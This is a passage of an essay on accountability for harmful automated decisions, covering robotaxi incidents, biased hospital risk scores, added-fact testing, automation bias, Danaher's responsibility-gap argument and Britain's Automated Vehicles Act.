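Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Because the cars run the same software, the 19 passes suggest a fault that can recur at any bus stop, rather than one driver's mistake. One correction can reach every car in a fleet, but this one didn't end the illegal passes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another on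 12 January, and Talk1370 reports one on 25 March.

The January case also shows that handing a decision to a person can fail. A remote-assistance error allowed the car to pass the bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB's findings were still preliminary then.

### When low spending looks like good health

A hospital record can be accurate but omit why a patient appears to need little help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that selected patients for an extra-care programme. The software ranked patients by predicted medical costs, as a measure of need, and did not use race.

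Black patients had lower costs on average than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing this gap would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose one patient has five chronic illnesses but costs only $4,000 a year because they can't get time off work to see a doctor. Another has three and costs $6,000 because they see doctors often. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still rank the second patient above the first, so greater accuracy can't correct the ranking as long as the model predicts cost instead of illness.

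The researchers and the software's developer then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act required American hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost software had no input for race, so a hospital could have searched as required and still missed it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

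### Whether people see more, and whether more data is safe

Human drivers and doctors also decide with limited views. Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The cars may be safer, which would be a good reason to keep them on the road, but it would not justify leaving a known gap that the company can correct.

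People also often notice that something is wrong before they know what it is. Cruise's own consultants accepted that an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and investigated before driving on. But the operator in Tempe was looking at a phone, so having a human in the car doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice. Koopman criticises the consultants for switching standards, sometimes comparing the robotaxi with a very capable machine and sometimes with an ordinary driver. Reviewers should choose the comparison before they see the result.

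The worry about collecting more data is harder to answer. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon note that a care robot may work better if it records more, but then the patient lives under constant observation. Someone can also use data on ethnicity or disability to discriminate.

Many of the facts a system lacks aren't personal. A tanker's hazard plate, for example, contains no information about its driver. When a fact is sensitive, a hospital can give it to an auditor but keep it out of the software that ranks patients. Obermeyer's team could find racial bias in such software only because the hospital had recorded patients' race. A nurse can also ask a patient why they rarely see a doctor.

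### Adding one fact at a time

Rewording tests keep the facts the same and change how someone presents them. An *added-fact test* does the opposite:

1. Take a case that the system has decided, and record its choice and the facts it used.
2. List facts that it lacked. Include facts from crash reports, complaints and appeals, and ask people outside the development team, such as cyclists, nurses or patients.
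3. Have reviewers write down which facts should change the choice, which shouldn't and which the law forbids the system to use.
4. Add one fact at a time, keep everything else the same, and record which decisions flip.
5. For each fact that should change the choice, check whether the system could obtain it in real use, and in time.

Developers shouldn't decide alone which possibilities are realistic. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software could have tracked the woman, even though the crash had already happened.

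This example reuses the earlier choice between braking towards a runner and hitting a parked vehicle, without any discount for responsibility. If the reviewers want the fewest serious injuries, each of three added facts should change the choice. The figures are invented and show expected serious injuries.

| Added fact | If the car brakes | If it hits the parked vehicle | Better choice | Can the car find out? |
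|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | Hit the vehicle | |
| Someone is asleep inside the vehicle | 0.10 | 0.13 | Brake | Rarely |
| The vehicle is a fuel tanker, with a 0.5% chance of a fire that injures 20 people | 0.10 | 0.16 | Brake | Usually, from its hazard plate |
| The car will bounce back into a motorcyclist's path | 0.10 | 0.14 | Brake | Only with a longer planning horizon |

If the system could obtain a fact but doesn't use it, the designers should add it. If it can't obtain the fact, they can have it assume the more dangerous possibility, for example that every parked vehicle has someone inside. That makes the car less likely to hit parked vehicles but puts the runner at greater risk, so the designers need to test the assumption too. They can also restrict where the system operates or how fast it drives.

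Handing the decision to a person works only if that person has enough time and can find out the missing fact. A triage officer can visit a patient or phone the family, but a remote worker who sees only the car's camera images may have no more information than the software.

In the extra-care programme, a tester would add to the case that the patient with five illnesses can't get time off work. The software has no field for this, so its ranking would stay the same. The hospital could then rank patients by illness instead of cost, and have a nurse review those with many diagnoses and few visits.

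Testing facts one at a time can miss what they mean in combination. A pedestrian who disappears from a car's tracking has usually just walked behind something, and a car that has been in a minor collision should usually clear the lane. But if a car has been in a collision and a pedestrian has disappeared, someone may be under the car. Twenty facts make 190 pairs, so a team should start by testing the pairs that appear in real incidents and add new ones after every crash or successful appeal. After hitting a pedestrian, a car that can't reliably tell whether anyone is underneath it should stay still until a person has checked.

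## Deciding who makes the choice and who answers for the harm

A system can wait for a person to decide only when there is time. A transplant surgeon offered a liver can read the donor's records, phone a colleague and turn the liver down. In the opening example, the car reaches the cyclist about 1.2 seconds after the bicycle appears, and Cruise's remote staff needed up to five seconds just to connect. For cars, people therefore make the choice when they set the planner's constraints and weights, possibly years before the crash.

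Four groups could make it:

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Has public authority and can bind everyone | Works slowly and can't foresee every case |
| Developer | Knows what the system can sense and do | Has money at stake |
| Operator or hospital | Knows the local roads or patients | May adopt different rules from its neighbours |
| Person on the spot | Can notice what nobody foresaw | Needs time, and may just follow the software |

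Developers have the most practical control over cars. *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Martins Martinho Bessa, 2022) reviewed industry reports and found that companies seemed to favour designs with the lowest liability risk. Developers' control is therefore a reason for concern, because those designs may not be the ones that injure the fewest people. The companies also differed on how much authority to give remote operators.

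It seems best to divide the decision. A legislature can forbid certain reasons for a choice and limit how far a rule may shift risk from one group to another, if it has the power to do so. Germany's federal parliament lacked that power for triage. Developers can turn those limits into settings and publish the effects. A hospital or fleet operator can adjust the settings within the limits, and staff can handle exceptions when they have time.

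### Whether clinicians correct the software

Hospitals often have time for review, but reviewers may show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

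No group worked without the software, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. Either way, the doctors didn't fully correct the software's errors.

Relying on software may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

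Neither study involved rationing. Over-reliance could be harder to detect in rationing decisions, because no later test shows which patient should have had the ventilator. A hospital can ask triage officers to write down their own ranking before they see the software's. It can also plant errors in training cases and count how many the officers catch.

### Danaher's case for delegating to machines

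Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes good if nobody is responsible for what a machine decides. The argument has four steps:

1. Some moral conflicts are tragic. Whatever people choose, they leave a moral remainder.
2. People cope by denying the conflict, delegating the choice or bearing it themselves, and each way has costs.
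3. Delegating to another person moves the distress to that person. Today's machines feel no distress, so delegating to them costs less.
4. People get this benefit only if they don't then trace the choice back to a human and blame them. They therefore have to accept some *responsibility gaps*, cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody is properly responsible for it.

Denial protects people from guilt and endless hesitation, but only while they ignore the truth. Delegation can settle disputes, as when two farmers let an arbitrator divide a field. But it can also concentrate the burden on a few people, such as content moderators who look at traumatic posts so that other users don't have to.

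Taking responsibility for the choice builds moral character, but it also invites excessive blame. Danaher cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who describes "moral crumple zones" in which a system's human user takes the blame for a design they did not control. For example, prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash but not Uber, whose own failings had contributed to it.

Danaher would delegate only tragic choices, and only to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also warns that too much delegation could weaken people's moral judgement. The colonoscopy results make this worry more plausible, although they concern a different skill.

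A lottery also doesn't suffer when it makes a choice. Danaher accepts that lotteries suit some cases, but thinks others, such as dividing a budget among hospital systems, require someone or something to weigh the values.

A harder objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget keep all the responsibility they would have had if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless, and that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

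### Who answers to the people harmed

Being blameless doesn't remove the duty to answer. The EU expert group led by Bonnefon separated five gaps that machines could open, which Danaher summarises:

- **accountability:** nobody explains the harm
- **culpability:** nobody is to blame
- **compensation:** nobody pays
- **obligation:** nobody has a duty to prevent or reduce the harm
- **virtue:** nobody is disposed to take responsibility.

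Danaher makes a good case for accepting a culpability gap. If a hospital chose its ventilator rule carefully and staff applied it correctly, C's family may have nobody to blame. Danaher also suggests social insurance funds, which would help compensate people for serious unexpected harm. But somebody must still be responsible for telling the family why C lost and for making any change to the rule for the next patient. Danaher therefore goes too far in hoping to relieve decision-makers of forward-looking responsibility as well.

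The comparison with an arbitrator supports this, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator for reasons and may be able to challenge the result. Danaher suggests that an opaque system may sometimes be better for tragic choices, because explicit trade-offs add to the burden of choosing. But opacity protects decision-makers by withholding reasons from the people harmed, and it makes a biased score harder to find.

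Another worry is *agency laundering*, in which an organisation hides its part in a harm behind a machine. Danaher proposes that people openly discuss a choice before delegating it, including whether it is really tragic. A hospital can protect its staff and remain accountable. Pittsburgh's triage officers, for example, make the choice so that the treating doctors don't have to, and the hospital's leaders can still answer for the rule.

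### Whether a machine can commit itself

Chang's account of hard choices gives a different reason to keep people involved. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) applies it to a choice between accountancy and music, much like Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist. More analysis can't settle this choice, so the person has to commit to putting either security or art first, and that commitment creates a new reason for one career. Kozlovski says that people making such choices are "not detectives but authors". An algorithm could pick a career for them, but they would lose the chance to shape their own lives.

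Like Herlitz, Kozlovski extends this to societies. The extension works better for writing a triage rule than for applying one, because a society can express its priorities in the rule, while a nurse who applies it isn't defining anyone's identity.

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots can't make such commitments because they lack *normative powers*, the ability to create reasons or duties by an act of will. A person who promises to help a friend creates a duty to do so, but a robot doesn't create any reason or duty by selecting an option.

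Nor do they think designers can fill the gap. Suppose a designer programs the ward's software to prefer patients like B to patients like C:

- The software no longer treats the choice as hard. It just ranks B higher.
- A patient like C with slightly better prospects may raise the same difficulty again.
- The designer may have no authority to commit the hospital, just as an outsider can't make a committee's decision for it in advance.

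Lack of authority is a serious problem for an engineer but much less of one for a legislature or hospital board, which can adopt policies for future cases. New hard cases will still arise, so the board should review its policy regularly. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that a robot could phone its user when it faces a hard choice, which might suit a delivery robot but not a car about to crash. They also raise the possibility of treating both options as good enough and flipping a coin. A hospital could do this if its board had approved a lottery.

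### Whether harmful decisions should be delegated at all

A consequentialist would delegate a decision to software if doing so reduced overall harm. Some non-consequentialists think delegation has a moral drawback even when it reduces harm. A responsible person can recognise that someone has a right not to be harmed, reason about conflicting rights and care about getting the answer right. Software can follow a rule that protects people, but not out of respect for them. On this view, people owe it to one another to entrust decisions about whom to harm only to agents who can want to do the right thing. The same reasoning would explain why few people would accept a psychopath as a judge, even one who usually gave correct verdicts.

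Non-consequentialists also value putting wrongs right. If machines cause fewer injuries but nobody can properly apologise for them, a society becomes safer but loses some of its ability to repair wrongs. Accepting many more deaths to preserve that ability would be perverse, though, because accountability is meant to protect those same people. Even when nobody is guilty, a company can owe compensation because its car caused the harm or because it profits from the fleet.

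The argument is therefore stronger where relying on human judgement leads to few extra deaths. Waymo's figures suggest that going back to human drivers would cause many more serious injuries, whereas having a person confirm each ventilator decision may delay a hospital by only minutes.

Non-consequentialism also affects whose interests a car may favour. Most people think a driver may refuse to die to save five strangers. But regulators have to treat everyone's life as equally important, so they may have to forbid a car from putting its owner first, even where the owner could do so as the driver. This is a good reason not to let buyers choose whom their cars protect.

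### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility before a crash happens:

- Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, such as its manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping it able to drive itself safely and legally.
- If a journey needs no one on board who could take over, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.
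- A *user-in-charge*, who could take control but isn't driving, commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. This protection normally ends if the car asks them to take over and they don't do so in the time allowed.

Companies also answer for what they tell the government. A person who gives false safety information, or withholds information the law requires, faces up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of a certain kind of incident, and an incident of that kind later kills or seriously injures someone. These penalties are for concealment rather than the outcome of a hard choice, so they avoid much of the unfair blame that worries Danaher.

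The Act's aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. A minister must set out the details in a statement of safety principles, and can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved that statement.

The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. The draft sets the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher. That is still above the level of the average driver, because the average includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers. The department rejected a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small for anyone to tell whether they meet one.

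Principle 6 comes closest to a rule for unavoidable harm. Under it, cars should seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, avoid a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any group, and minimise the potential for harm when risks arise. These aims can conflict, as in the earlier example with lone cyclists, where hitting the smaller number halved the deaths but doubled each cyclist's risk. The draft doesn't define "disproportionate", so a developer could defend either rule.

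The Department for Transport's companion paper, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents objected that the plan relied too heavily on manufacturers' own safety cases. The objection is fair, because a manufacturer that wrote the planner's weights may not see them as a choice it needs to defend.

Most of the system is not yet operating. In June 2026, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier Act from 2018. The consultation closed in September. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister, Lightwood (2026), said that the final principles would go before Parliament in 2027. Business Car reports that the government wants the regulations in place from the second half of that year. Local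 politicians are also working on their own tests. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee considers criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, including road danger, congestion and accessibility.

### The decision record

Whoever makes the choice should write it down before the system goes into use. These two records are illustrations:

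| Entry | Car's trajectory planner | Ward's ventilator rule |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Always brake; lowest total risk; protect the worst off | Survival gain; order of arrival; lottery |
| Constraints | No use of age or sex; at most a 5% risk of serious injury to an uninvolved person | No use of age, disability or long-term life expectancy |
| Rule | Lowest total risk; brake in the lane if no path meets the constraints | Largest gain in the chance of surviving to discharge; lottery for exact ties |
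| Weights | Each person's risk counts equally | Each life counts equally |
| Approved by | Named safety director, with date | Named board members, with date |
| Known gaps | Can't tell whether a parked vehicle is occupied | Coma score can misjudge patients with speech disabilities |
| Review date | In 12 months, or after any serious injury | Before each winter, or after any successful appeal |

If a system counts each life equally, the record should include that rule, because equal weighting is also a choice. The record should also include the rejected options, since a family may reasonably ask why the hospital didn't draw lots.

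Making a named person responsible is more useful than making a department responsible. The British Act lets ministers require a company to nominate an individual responsible for its safety information. If that information is false, the nominated person can share criminal liability, unless they took all reasonable precautions. A hospital could similarly name the person who must explain its rule to families.

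The system should also log individual cases, recording the options available, the facts it used and any human override. Repeated overrides are a reason to hold the review early.

### After someone has been harmed

An investigation should establish what happened before anyone decides whom to punish. The British Act creates inspectors who look for causes but don't assign blame or liability, while the minister separately decides on sanctions. Many respondents to the call for evidence supported this approach. Hospitals can also separate investigation from punishment. Engineers and nurses have more reason to speak openly to someone who isn't building a case against them.

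The injured person or their family should then get a plain-language explanation of which options existed, why the system chose the one it did and who approved the rule. Britain's draft principles leave explainability to other parts of the regulatory framework. Unless those parts require it, a developer could meet all ten principles without being able to give a family a useful explanation.

Compensation shouldn't depend on finding a culprit. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes that the 2018 Act confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. Under the 2024 Act, the minister can also order a company to make amends, but only if it broke a regulatory requirement or its car committed a traffic infraction. That power doesn't cover a car that obeyed every rule and still had to hit someone, so in a true dilemma victims depend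 on insurance. Money is a less obvious remedy when a patient loses a ventilator to someone with a stronger claim, and the patient's family may need an honest account and an apology more.

The people who approved the rule must also decide whether to keep it. A harm doesn't prove the rule was wrong, since every rule for these decisions will harm someone. If the system didn't follow the rule, engineers should repair the system. If the system lacked an important fact, the team should deal with that gap first. If the approvers foresaw and accepted this kind of harm, changing the rule may move the risk to other people, and the approvers should say who those people are before changing it.
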